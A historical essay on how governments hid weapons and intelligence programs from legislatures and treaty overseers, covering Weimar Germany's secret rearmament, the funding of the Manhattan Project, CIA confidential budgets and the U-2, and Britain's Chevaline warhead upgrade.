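# Secret programs and hidden budgets: how states and companies have kept new capabilities from their overseers

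## What is hidden, from whom, and an early case: Germany after 1919

A secret program is work on a weapon, an intelligence system or some other capability that a state or company hides from outsiders. The usual justification is that an enemy or competitor must not find out. But states and companies have also repeatedly hidden programs from legislatures, treaty partners, regulators, boards of directors and voters, who had a right to know and learned the truth late or from a newspaper. Artificial intelligence has given the problem a new form, because a company can build a model and use it internally before anyone outside has seen it.

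An overseer is a person or body with a right to know about an activity and to check it, and overseers differ in what they can ask for. A legislature grants money through appropriations, which are legal permissions to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose, so it has a claim to know the true sum and purpose. A court can demand honest evidence in the case before it. Treaty partners can demand whatever the treaty lists, which may include troop numbers or visits by an inspectorate. The best-known modern example of such inspection is the safeguards system, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. A regulator gets the tests and incident reports that the law names, and a company's board should hear from its managers about anything that could ruin the firm. Voters have the weakest claim to detail, but they have a strong claim to the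 broad facts because they have to judge the people who keep the secrets.

A state or company can hide a program's existence, purpose, size or progress, and it can hide one of these while the others are known. A town may know that a design office exists while nobody outside the office knows that it designs submarines. A government may admit to having an army but understate the number of soldiers. Or it may admit to research but hide how close it is to a working weapon. Outsiders find progress hard to check because a laboratory looks much the same from the road whether or not it has succeeded.

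Much secrecy is lawful. A legislature can agree to leave spending out of the published accounts (called a black budget) and have a few of its members examine the true figures in private. Officials can also restrict a secret to a compartment, a group of people specifically cleared to know it, so that a general security clearance is not enough. The special access programs of the United States are an example. These arrangements become concealment from the overseers when the overseers are shut out or given a false account. In an intermediate case, an auditor can see every payment but has no power to object to any of them. The German navy employed an auditor on these terms in the 1920s.

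A sizeable program also uses land, power, and materials, makes purchases, and employs staff who sometimes talk. When its owners cannot hide this activity, they explain it with a cover story, such as a trading firm that buys the parts or a civilian use for an aircraft. The cover story requires money that published accounts do not explain, which attracts the attention of creditors and financial journalists.

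To say how long a secret lasted, we need three dates: when a rival learned of the program, when the overseers did, and when the public did. These dates can be decades apart and come in any order. If the rival learns first and the overseers are still given the false account, the secrecy protects the program only from people at home.

### Forbidden work on Soviet soil

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 soldiers, strictly limited its weapons and dissolved its General Staff (German History in Documents and Images, *Philipp Scheidemann Opposes the Acceptance of the Treaty of Versailles*). It also banned tanks and an air force. An Allied control commission monitored compliance inside Germany. The Reichswehr, the Weimar Republic's armed forces, responded by moving part of the forbidden work to Soviet Russia, where the commission had no authority.

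The arrangement began in 1921. According to *Mit dem Rücken zur Sowjetunion*, a German study of Social Democratic foreign policy between 1924 and 1927, it covered a Junkers factory for military aircraft, the training of airmen and the production of poison gas. A front company called Gefu, nominally a society for promoting commercial enterprises, handled the dealings with Soviet agencies. The Reichswehr ran a school for fighter pilots at Lipetsk from the mid-1920s to 1933 under the name "Scientific Experimental and Personnel Training Station". It bought fifty Dutch Fokker fighters for the school, using a fictitious order from Argentina as cover. A tank school near Kazan followed in 1929. Its codename, Kama, combined the first letters of Kazan and Malbrandt, the name of an officer.

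Inspectors had trouble finding even fixed works inside Germany, on territory they could visit. In *Die Militärkontrolle überlebt* (1926), the Social Democratic Party (SPD) daily Vorwärts reported a French columnist's remark that the Allied commission had needed six months to discover new fortifications at Königsberg, Glogau and Küstrin.

### December 1926

Much of the evidence that members of the Reichstag, the German parliament, held by the end of 1926 came from Junkers, a contractor with financial claims on the Reichswehr ministry. In the early summer of 1926, the firm sent a memorandum to a number of deputies to strengthen those claims, and on 25 June members of the budget committee asked for an explanation. The SPD, then in opposition, also had other sources. The police chief of the Baltic port of Stettin, a party member, knew of 300,000 shells shipped from Leningrad because his office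 had dealt with the unloading. According to *Mit dem Rücken zur Sowjetunion*, two workmen who had spent part of that year in the gas factory probably supplied details of it.

On 1 December 1926, five SPD deputies privately presented their material to the defence minister, Otto Gessler, in front of Chancellor Wilhelm Marx and Foreign Minister Gustav Stresemann. Gessler confirmed it and added that ammunition production had since stopped. The budget committee was discussing the army and navy estimates that day without Gessler. Its Communist members wanted to send for him, but the SPD members helped to block them. Vorwärts later explained that they did so because he was meeting the SPD's own leaders at that hour. The committee responsible for examining military spending therefore worked through the published figures while Gessler admitted elsewhere what those figures left out.

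Two days later the Manchester Guardian published a report by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt. Its headline was "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany", according to Far Outliers (2024), a blog that reproduces an account from Frank McDonough's history *The Weimar Years*. Voigt described the Junkers factory, the gas plants, an exchange of officers, and six ships that had brought arms to Stettin in November. A German Foreign Office note dated the shipments to the summer, so either Voigt had the month wrong or there was more than one delivery. Vorwärts printed a translation of the report on 5 December.

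Publishing the story in Manchester first was useful because a German newspaper that exposed secret armament risked a charge of treason. Vorwärts could now answer that it had merely told Germans what foreigners were reading. The Communist press accused the SPD politician Rudolf Breitscheid of planting the story, which both he and Voigt denied. But SPD politicians had known of the shells since mid-November, and *Mit dem Rücken zur Sowjetunion* argues that Voigt would have had no reason to wait if he had known then too. On that reasoning, the facts reached Voigt from the party, though nobody has shown who passed them on.

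The government's most urgent concern was Geneva, where Stresemann was negotiating an end to Allied military control. The semi-official news agency denied the report, and the government told the press to drop the subject as far as possible. Stresemann got his agreement on 12 December, and nobody in the negotiations had mentioned the work in Russia.

The SPD leaders Hermann Müller and Philipp Scheidemann then signalled that the party would forgo a full debate if the government announced talks on bringing it into a coalition. On 15 December Müller promised that the SPD's speaker would treat Russian matters with the utmost caution or not mention them. That evening the party's deputies overturned the plan. The next day Scheidemann told the full Reichstag about the Soviet munitions, the illegal funding and the army's ties to right-wing groups. The Weimar Republic's *December 1926* records that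 he also described the evasion of the 100,000-man limit. The Press Association's *German Politics* reported cries of "knave" and "traitor" before the Nationalists walked out. Marx declined to answer and, according to the Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926), said the details concerned past events. His government lost a vote of no confidence on 17 December, when the Nationalists also voted against it for their own reasons.

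France and Britain, which were both Germany's rivals and its overseers under the treaty, seem to have learned of this well before the Reichstag did, so by 1926 the secrecy was working mainly against Germans. *Republicans versus Monarchists in Germany* (The Spectator, 1926) observed that British newspapers had for months been publishing facts withheld from the German public. Moritz Schlesinger, a German consul general who dealt with Russia, wrote on 18 December that foreign governments had known for many years because German officers in Russia moved about so carelessly. Schlesinger belonged to the SPD and had some interest in arguing that its revelations did no harm. But Scheidemann had also told the ministers on 1 December that the French knew part of the material, and the silence at Geneva is consistent with this.

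Some German overseers had known something before that year. According to Schlesinger, Polish socialists gave the SPD its first information in 1922. The party had weaker evidence then, and a disclosure would have disgraced Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat who was president of the republic, and therefore commander in chief of the Reichswehr, until February 1925.

### Captain Lohmann's money

The navy's secret came out the following summer through its finances. Captain Walter Lohmann headed its transport division and, from early 1923, controlled its "black" funds. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, an anonymous study based on captured naval papers and cabinet minutes, traces where the money for rearmament came from. At least $25 million came from the sale of warships and submarines scrapped on Allied orders. About $2.5 million was the navy's share of money that the Reichstag had voted during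 the French occupation of the Ruhr, and a slightly smaller sum came from other sources. A single inspector, picked by Lohmann, audited the payments. He could catch bad bookkeeping but not question what the money was for.

Lohmann used these funds to support a submarine design bureau in the Netherlands, which kept in touch with naval headquarters through a dummy firm. In 1926 he helped arrange the construction of one of its submarines at Cadiz, Spain. He also bought an aircraft company to test "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers, and financed a flying service that trained about a dozen naval officers a year. Much of this activity was publicly visible as business, but cover stories hid its purpose. Lohmann kept some projects even from the navy's commander in chief, protected by the same secrecy rules that hid the navy's activities from the Allies.

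By about 1926 the funds were running down, so he tried to refill them through business ventures. He backed a scheme to raise sunken ships by encasing them in ice, another to make motor fuel from potatoes, and a company meant to win the British bacon market from the Danes. They all failed. Between 1924 and 1927 he also put more than $2.5 million, in five grants, into Phoebus, a film company with a capital of about $1 million. He did so partly to fund patriotic films and partly because he hoped to use its foreign offices for intelligence. He told his superiors about only one of the grants. In 1927 he guaranteed two further loans, which he himself signed in the name of the state.

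Phoebus went on losing money. Kurd Wenkel, a financial writer at the Berliner Tageblatt, suspected that somebody official was propping it up, and a former director who had left in disgust told him who. Wenkel checked the story and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927. He correctly traced the money to the navy but wrongly thought its purpose was to strengthen the political right. He also named the bank through which Lohmann paid for nearly everything, a lead that could have exposed the whole structure if anyone had followed it.

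The cabinet kept the matter quiet. It put pressure on Wenkel's newspaper, and Chancellor Marx spoke to the party leaders one by one to secure their silence. The government still needed the Reichstag, because the guaranteed loans had fallen due and only a special appropriation could pay them. It first announced that Gessler and the head of the navy would leave their posts (the Bundesarchiv's *Kabinettsbildung*, a file from the Reich Chancellery, dates Gessler's request to 4 January 1928). The deputies then approved the money without pressing the government on why a transport officer had been financing films. Ernst Schneller, a Communist, correctly said that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. He added that Germany's former enemies were helping as part of a capitalist assault on the Soviet Union, and the serious newspapers ignored him.

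The foreign press missed the breach of the treaty. The CIA study suggests that policymakers in London and Paris understood it and chose to ignore it, but this is a guess, because the study was written without access to British or French diplomatic reports.

The same accounts had deceived both parliament and the treaty partners. This was almost unavoidable, because the Reichstag debated and published its budgets. An honest entry for submarine design would have revealed the work to the Allied powers on the same day as to the deputies, so any figure meant to mislead the control commission also had to mislead the legislature. Ministers could have briefed a few deputies in confidence. They did approach party leaders in 1927, but only after the newspapers had the story, and they wanted silence.

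Exposure did change how the program was managed. Late in 1927 the cabinet set up a secret supervisory commission, made up of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the state audit office, which had to approve every clandestine project. The navy put money diverted from public budget items into a special "B" budget under an ordinary budget officer. Illegal spending then tripled, from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. By the CIA study's own figures, this was still below the average in Lohmann's day, when nearly $30 million over less than five years came to more than $6 million a year, though the study calls the later spending considerably larger. The study found no further abuse of the kind Lohmann had practised. The program's purpose became public much later, on 27 November 1945, when prosecutors at Nuremberg read out the contents list of a German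 naval history that described Lohmann's activities as a foundation for the rapid rebuilding of the fleet from 1935.

### The Weltbühne trial

In March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a small left-wing weekly in Berlin, published an article on German aviation by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer who wrote as Heinz Jäger. It gave details of the air force the Reichswehr was secretly building. The state prosecuted Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, for treason and the betrayal of military secrets, and in November 1931 a court sentenced each to eighteen months in prison. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served just under eight months before a Christmas amnesty in 1932, and he later received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935.

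The trial warned other editors clearly enough, but it was a poor way to keep the secret. Convicting a man of betraying a military secret implied that there was one, and foreign newspapers read the verdict as a sign that Germany was returning to its prewar militarism.

By then five years of disclosures had stopped very little. In 1926 the army's leaders had told the civilian government about their secret programs, and with its help they then planned an army of 21 divisions by 1938. The SPD had used its discoveries mostly against the Communists, whose Soviet patrons it could accuse of arming the German right. Hermann Müller, one of the five deputies who had confronted Gessler in December 1926, became chancellor in June 1928. On his first day in office he reluctantly agreed to send another group of student pilots to Lipetsk. The tank school at Kama opened in 1929. Both schools closed in 1933,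 when Hitler's government moved the training to Germany.

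## How the Manhattan Project was paid for, 1942 to 1946

The United States Congress, like the Reichstag, published its appropriations, and an entry naming an atomic bomb would have alerted Germany. American officials therefore hid the money. Unlike German ministers in the 1920s, however, they privately told the leaders of both houses what the money was for in 1944, before asking for a large new sum. They gave vaguer hints to members of two House subcommittees in closed session. The other members voted for the money without being told its purpose, under a budget heading called "Expediting Production".

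### From $6,000 to $2.2 billion

In October 1939 Alexander Sachs, an economist who informally advised President Franklin Roosevelt, brought him a letter from Albert Einstein. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and he believed that Germany was already supporting such research. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999), a short history for the US Department of Energy. He then set up a committee, which asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and in February 1940 the government made its first payment, of $6,000. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, an online copy of Gosling's text, connects the payment with experiments at Columbia University, where Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard hoped to start a chain reaction in a pile of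 natural uranium, though Fermi thought a bomb unlikely.

That June the uranium committee came under the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. The NDRC had $10 million for more than 200 contracts, which covered radar, optics and chemical engineering as well as fission (Blank, *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush*, 2023). On 9 October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt what British scientists had found and what a bomb might cost. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible, but not to go beyond research and development without further permission (Atomic Archive). The president also indicated that he would find the funds (National Constitution Center, *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, 2018).

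From December 1941 five men set the policy: Bush, his colleague James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. The group's only formal tie to Congress was Wallace, who presided over the Senate as vice president. That December the scientists' committee gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue one line of work on separating uranium.

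Costs rose once the government began to build factories. The Army took over in 1942 and ran the work through a new engineer district, the Manhattan District, from which the project took its name. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Bush's report to him itemised half a billion dollars, about a quarter of what the government eventually spent, according to Atomic Archive. As far as surviving accounts show, no member of Congress had yet knowingly voted for any of this. Officials paid for the bomb with part of the money that Congress had appropriated to the Army Corps of Engineers.

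This description of the early funding comes from Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who covers Congress, in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She did not know exactly how the officials managed it. The historian Barton Bernstein severely criticized her newspaper article on the subject, complaining that it had mostly rediscovered what historians already knew and that it contained a number of errors. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) reproduces the passage. Edmondson's account is most reliable where a War Department document from the time supports it, as one does on the source of the money.

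By the end of the war the project had cost about $2.2 billion. The money paid for production plants, whole towns in Tennessee, Washington and New Mexico, and university research. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* puts the modern equivalent at about $37 billion.

### The briefings of 1944

By 1944 officials feared that Germany might be ahead, and they thought siphoning money from other accounts was no longer enough. They wanted Congress to vote about $800 million, more than a third of the final cost. Stimson, Marshall and Bush met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and other House leaders. Rayburn later said that he had never heard of Bush before, but Marshall made a great impression. Marshall could not attend the separate meeting with senators, and Stimson recorded his disappointment in his diary. Elmer Thomas, one of the senators present, was astonished by the idea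 that a single aircraft could carry such a bomb, and wrote in a memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" until that day.

The officials asked the leaders to hide the money and then to discourage questions about it. Neither Rayburn nor Thomas could judge the science, so they agreed out of trust in the officials. Edmondson got the impression from the officials' papers that they spoke to the leaders as equals but regarded the briefing as a chore necessary to get the funds.

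Accounts differ on how many legislators learned of the bomb in this way. Statecraft gives eight in its introduction, while Edmondson says "seven or eight" at one point and seven at another. They probably differ because the participants avoided writing anything down. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson had to work from Stimson's diary, Thomas's memoir, Army records and an interview that Rayburn gave a historian, and a count based on such sources can easily be off by one. The total also depends on whether it includes anyone the leaders then told. A speaker in the Scientific American article gives a lower figure, "one or two key senators", which cannot be right because it leaves out the House, including Rayburn.

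Congress then approved the bomb's funding under the heading "Expediting Production", and nobody asked about that heading. The published report on the hearings explained it with a paragraph about modern equipment for the armed forces. Members argued at length about cadet training and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air force. Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found one senator who objected to an unrelated provision.

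### What Patterson told the subcommittees

The published record contains little about the project's funding, partly because officials dealt with the subject off the record. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, supervised the "Expediting Production" money. On 25 February 1945 he reviewed the project's funding for Stimson in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). He called it "a constant problem" to get funds from Congress while keeping the project secret, and confirmed that the money had come from Corps of Engineers appropriations and "Expediting Production".

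Patterson added that he and Marshall had both testified about the project in closed session. The department had occasionally told the House Subcommittee on Military Appropriations, in general terms, that a secret project was the reason for the large requests under the two headings. Two weeks before he wrote, Patterson had also gone to the subcommittee that handled requests for money beyond the original budget, seeking permission to move other War Department funds into "Expediting Production", which was running short. He told the members that the president had ordered the project, that it was of the greatest importance to winning the war, and that it had already cost $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions, and the members raised no objection.

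Statecraft's claim that the money was "hidden from all but eight legislators" is therefore too simple. Seven or eight legislators knew about a bomb. A larger group knew that a secret project was absorbing the funds, and some of them knew the running total, but they did not know what the project would produce. Patterson had little reason to invent these sessions in a private note to his chief, but he may have had some reason to overstate how much was disclosed in them, since a record of having informed Congress would be useful if the bomb failed.

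Patterson proposed that Stimson consult the leaders to whom he had already spoken "and also the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees". This suggests that as late as February 1945 Stimson had not himself briefed the two chairmen.

### Truman and Engel ask to visit

Members of Congress could tell without a briefing that a large project was under way. Patterson put the workforce at 120,000, and the Army had struggled to recruit that many workers. Constituents wrote and talked about the project, and stories of waste and expensive housing reached Washington. Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members, who could see the project's size but learn nothing official about its nature.

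The first serious inquiry came from Harry Truman's Senate committee on waste in war spending. The committee decided to visit the installation at Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but was not fully briefed until Roosevelt's death in April made him president.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Subcommittee on Military Appropriations, was harder to put off. He travelled to military sites at his own expense to look for waste, and early in 1944 he insisted on inspecting the project at once. Patterson talked him out of it for the time being, but a year later Engel wrote to Stimson. Patterson thought the letter indiscreet because Engel had dictated it to a stenographer.

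On 24 February 1945 Patterson and General Leslie Groves, the project's director, met Engel and two other Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, in Taber's office. Engel said that as a member of the Appropriations Committee he had a duty to ask how the War Department was spending public money. He had gone as far as he was willing to go, he said, and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that Bush and leading industrial companies backed the project and that nobody must discuss it publicly. By his own account to Stimson, he also told the three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project. Either the official in charge of the budget heading did not know what the money was buying, or he misled the committee members and told Stimson so without apparent embarrassment.

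As a compromise, Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson and thought it would satisfy Engel for a while. Such a breakdown could answer a charge of extravagance without revealing what the money was for. Captain Lohmann's auditor had worked within much the same limits. Patterson wanted a decision by Tuesday night because the House was due to debate the deficiency request on Wednesday. Engel could ask an awkward question in public, even though he could not compel the Army to tell him anything.

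Patterson also proposed that the leaders choose two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion" to tour the main sites. Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. Roosevelt approved the trip, but Edmondson believes that he died before it took place and that Truman had to approve it again. Groves later claimed that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson treats his account with caution and could find no record of what Engel thought.

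### What the workers knew and what the Soviet Union knew

The project kept its own staff ignorant by dividing the work into compartments. The research committee had adopted strict rules of this kind in 1940, and the Army built on them. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes background investigations, censorship, undercover inquiries and eleven branch intelligence offices from New York to Pasadena. Someone could help run a uranium separation plant in Tennessee without knowing that a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, would put the uranium into a weapon. According to Atomic Archive, many workers learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima.

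The investigators traced most leaks to carelessness or ignorance, but one leak to the press came from the legislators who had attended the briefings. Rayburn told a historian that he had seen one of them talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter kept quiet. Wartime censorship would have made the story difficult to print anyway. The incident gives some support to the Army's fear of telling Congress more, since only seven or eight of them had been briefed and one had apparently talked.

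But the most damaging disclosures came from inside the laboratories. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the project with the British scientists, passed information to the Soviet Union. So did Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos. According to The Nation, Hall feared an American monopoly of atomic weapons after the war and hoped that a Soviet bomb would deter the United States from using its own. In late October 1944 he travelled to New York, giving his nineteenth birthday as the reason, but he had decided to hand over details of the implosion trigger he was working on. Niels Bohr and Joseph Rotblat, both older physicists, had shared his worry but acted openly. Bohr urged Roosevelt to share information with the Soviets, and Rotblat left the project.

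*Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills’ ‘Bomb Power’*, a book review, reports that Soviet intelligence knew how far the Americans had got and had details of the device tested in July 1945. Joseph Stalin had put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of the Soviet project in December 1944. Stalin showed little surprise when Truman mentioned a new weapon to him at Potsdam. The Soviet Union therefore knew about the bomb project by 1944 at the latest, while nearly all of Congress and the public learned of it only in August 1945.

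Secrecy towards Congress may still have served a purpose, since the Army wanted to keep Germany from speeding up its own research and to use the bomb with the greatest possible surprise. But the Army took risks with people it needed that it would not take with people who might check its work. In 1943 a counterintelligence officer reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, might still have a connection with the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project". The known spies turned out to be other people. Nobody seems to have questioned Engel's loyalty, yet he was still trying to get into Oak Ridge in 1945.

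### August 1945 and the question of consent

The secret ended when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The government then released accounts it had prepared in advance, some of them by William Laurence, a New York Times science reporter whom Groves had invited into the secret sites in Tennessee, Washington and New Mexico (History News Network's *A Star Times Reporter was Paid by Government Agencies He Covered*). Laurence had seen places that the War Department would not let Truman's committee visit. Within days the Army also published the Smyth report, a technical and administrative history by the physicist Henry Smyth that outlined for Congress and the public what the money had bought.

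The disclosure had limits. Groves told Congress that death from radiation was "a very pleasant way to die". Kaplan (2023), in *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project*, concludes from declassified documents that Groves misled Congress and the public about radiation, at first because he did not know better and later deliberately. The Army's internal history of the district has a chapter on its "legislative contacts", according to the contents list of The Black Vault's *Manhattan District History, Written Circa Late 1940s*.

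The wartime arrangement has a serious defence, which bears on recent calls for an AI project on the same model. The country was at war, and its leaders believed Germany might build the bomb first. They told the leaders of Congress before asking for the $800 million. The secrecy also ended. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, and the Army handed control to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in January 1947, as Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Secrecy also made the work faster. Groves knew the money would come as long as the White House backed him, so he could commit hundreds of millions of dollars to unproven processes without the normal political arguments.

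Parts of this defence are weaker than they look. Gosling writes that an intelligence mission dispelled Allied fears of a German bomb in 1944, yet Patterson was still refusing to answer Engel in February 1945. By then the case for secrecy rested mainly on surprising Japan. Nobody had set an end date for the secrecy either. It ended because the bomb worked and the president used it, and at the start of 1943 nobody knew whether the bomb would be ready before the war ended. The project also skipped pilot plants to save time, which led to shutdowns and long troubleshooting. A committee that knew about this risk might reasonably have asked about it.

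Part of the problem with the leaders' consent is that they were asked only after the work had begun. Roosevelt approved the plants in December 1942, and by the summer of 1943 the Army was building on a vast scale. When Stimson came to see Rayburn in 1944, the leaders could refuse more money only by abandoning work on which the government had already spent a great deal.

The deeper objection is constitutional, because the US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law, and Congress makes law by voting. A Speaker can schedule a vote or discourage a question, but he cannot consent for several hundred members who do not know what they are approving. Representative Garamendi (2026), in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, argues that Congress as a body has a responsibility to shape nuclear weapons policy, including the acquisition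 of the weapons. On that view, the briefings were valuable but could not substitute for the consent of Congress as a whole. The members who voted in 1944 authorised the sum, but the stated purpose was too vague to show that the money was for a new kind of weapon.

Officials could have come closer to a real appropriation without publishing anything. In the closed sessions they were already holding, they could have told the full appropriations subcommittees what the project was for and let them vote on it. Each additional person told would have increased the risk of a leak, and Rayburn's encounter with the reporter had shown that the risk was real. But the subcommittees already knew that a very large, secret project existed, and Patterson reported no leak from them. The journalist Tim Weiner, whose book *Blank Check* Edmondson cites, regards the 1944 line item as the first American black budget,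 a wartime device for one project that later governments extended to many others in peacetime.

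## Secret budgets become permanent, 1947 to 1976

The secrecy over the atomic bomb's budget ended with the war. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded in 1947, needed hidden money every year, and Congress created a legal way to provide it. An early CIA draft, "Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1947", let the director account for confidential spending by signing a certificate. The House of Representatives' *A Bill to provide for the administration of the Central Intelligence Agency* (1949) went to the Armed Services Committee on 14 February. The committee returned it with amendments ten days later, and it became law on 20 June.

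### The transfer and the certificate

The Act hid the money in two stages. A provision still in the US Code's *General authorities* lets any government agency transfer money to the CIA if the president's budget office approves, even if other laws restrict moving money between appropriations. A second provision, also still in the US Code (2018), exempts the CIA from the ordinary rules on spending it. For confidential, extraordinary or emergency purposes, the director's signed certificate replaces the voucher that normally shows an auditor what a payment was for.

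Congress had allowed certificates of this kind as early as 1793, when it let the president certify sums spent on foreign relations without saying what they had bought. But when Congress later gave the State Department and the FBI confidential funds, it voted the money to them directly and published the amount. The 1949 Act made it possible to hide the amount and the recipient as well.

The Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), the report of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, describes how the CIA was funded in the early 1970s. After the budget office reviewed the CIA's request, the office's director told the chairmen of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees how much the agency was to get and which other agencies' estimates contained the money. Special subcommittees, whose members' names were not public until 1974, considered the request in closed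 session. Both houses then voted on the other agencies' appropriations, which included the CIA's money. Finally, the chairmen told the budget office how much had been approved and which appropriations actually contained it, and the Treasury transferred the money to the CIA using routine documents.

Representative Edward Koch once asked CIA director Richard Helms whether the agency's money might be hidden under Social Security. According to Koch, whose account the Church Committee cites, Helms answered that the agency had not yet tried hiding it there but might consider it.

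In CIA's *Confidential Funds*, a study from about 1953, the agency's own lawyers wrote that the certificate seemed to give the director absolute power over confidential money. They warned that the agency had to guard constantly against abuse, because Congress would probably investigate if an abuse became known.

### Paying for the U-2

In November 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a Lockheed design for an unarmed aircraft that could photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet. According to CIA (1992), he wanted to keep the project away from the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalries between the services. The scientists who promoted the design wanted civilians to run the flights because they feared armed military aircraft could provoke a war. The CIA therefore took charge of what became the U-2, and its director, Allen Dulles, gave the job to his assistant Richard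 Bissell. At a Pentagon meeting on 3 December, Bissell asked who would pay for the airframes. Nobody answered, because everyone else expected the CIA to pay.

According to *Developing the U-2*, a chapter of the CIA's internal history, Dulles had a Contingency Reserve Fund for covert activities, which he could use with the approval of the president and the budget director. In mid-December Eisenhower authorised $35 million from it. The chapter does not identify which department's appropriation had supplied the reserve, and it mentions no vote or consultation in Congress before the money was committed.

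On 22 December the CIA signed a preliminary contract with Lockheed under the codename OARFISH. Lockheed asked for $26 million for twenty aircraft, a trainer and spares. The CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, insisted on $22.5 million because the rest of the $35 million had to cover cameras and life-support equipment. Lockheed needed cash before the formal contract was ready, so on 21 February 1955 Bissell wrote a cheque for $1.25 million and posted it to the home of the company's chief engineer, Kelly Johnson (Richelson, 2013, *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*). The two sides settled on a final price of $18,977,597 in 1958.

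Secrecy saved time on the U-2, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Without competitive bidding, fewer companies learned of the aircraft, and Lockheed could buy parts without public tenders. Lockheed delivered the aircraft on time and under budget, but the price excluded the engines. The Air Force supplied those from production meant for its bombers, tankers and other aircraft, because a separate order might have revealed the project. Appropriations for other aircraft therefore probably covered some of the U-2's cost.

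The good result also owed a lot to the people involved. Bissell could commit up to $100,000 on his own authority, and larger sums needed only Dulles's approval. In the 1920s Captain Lohmann had similar freedom and put the German navy's money into a film company, a purchase the certificate would also have covered.

The Soviet Union learned of the U-2 once it was flying over Soviet territory, and shot one down on 1 May 1960. The American public then learned of the flights, but the CIA kept the finances secret for another half-century. In the 1998 version of its history, the CIA blacked out the $35 million and even the words "concept of covert funding", but left in the scientists' original estimate of $22 million about ten pages earlier. It released the full figures in 2013.

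Satellites had to be concealed differently because a rocket launch is hard to hide. The government flew its CORONA photographic satellites under the name Discoverer and presented them as a scientific program. It declassified CORONA in 1995.

### Britain and Chevaline

Britain hid the cost of its nuclear weapons inside ordinary defence spending. Clement Attlee's government began work on an atomic bomb in 1947 and spread the cost across other votes, the blocks of money that Parliament approves. A later government did much the same with Chevaline, an upgrade to the warheads of the Polaris submarine missile. Parliament did not learn of it until 24 January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, put its cost at about £1,000 million. A week later he explained that development was nearly complete and that spending had passed its peak (Hansard, 1980). By then, members could no longer make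 much difference by refusing the money.

Pym would not give annual figures because, he said, they would indicate the project's timetable. In May, Lord Gardiner asked which votes had funded the project. According to Hansard, the government named Vote 2 of the first class of estimates but again refused a yearly breakdown. Parliament had authorised the spending only in the limited sense that Congress had authorised the bomb in 1944.

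The missing figures made it hard to find out when the cost had risen. In Hansard (1982), Lord Jenkins asked whether the original estimate had been less than £450 million. Chevaline looks three times as expensive as the original Polaris program only if inflation is ignored. Polaris cost about £330 million between 1963 and 1972, but in Hansard (1985) a defence minister told the Commons that it would have cost roughly ten times as much in 1984–85 prices, while Chevaline and new missile motors together came to about £2,000 million.

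The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, received the ministry's estimate of about £1,000 million for Chevaline in 1981, according to Hansard. The estimate appeared in connection with the committee's ninth report of the 1981–82 session. Chevaline entered service in the summer of 1982, so the committee could draw lessons from the project but had been told too late to influence it. In Hansard (1984) the chairman asked the House to take note of the report in a single motion with 45 others. In its report on the 2024–25 accounts, according to UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*, the committee found that the ministry was still not open enough with Parliament about nuclear spending, which had reached £10.9 billion, or 18 per cent of the defence budget.

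### The Statement and Account clause

American critics of secret budgets could cite the Constitution. It forbids any spending without an appropriation and requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money "from time to time".

They argue that the word "all" in the clause on its face includes money for the CIA. The Treasury published an annual Combined Statement of the government's receipts and spending, but it had no entry for the CIA. The overall total was correct. But if the Navy had passed $10 million of a $100 million item to the CIA, the statement would still have shown the Navy spending $100 million, misleading readers about the Navy too. Briefing Congress could not fix this, because the clause was also meant to let voters check Congress. The Church Committee accepted this argument and concluded that the practice apparently violated the Constitution.

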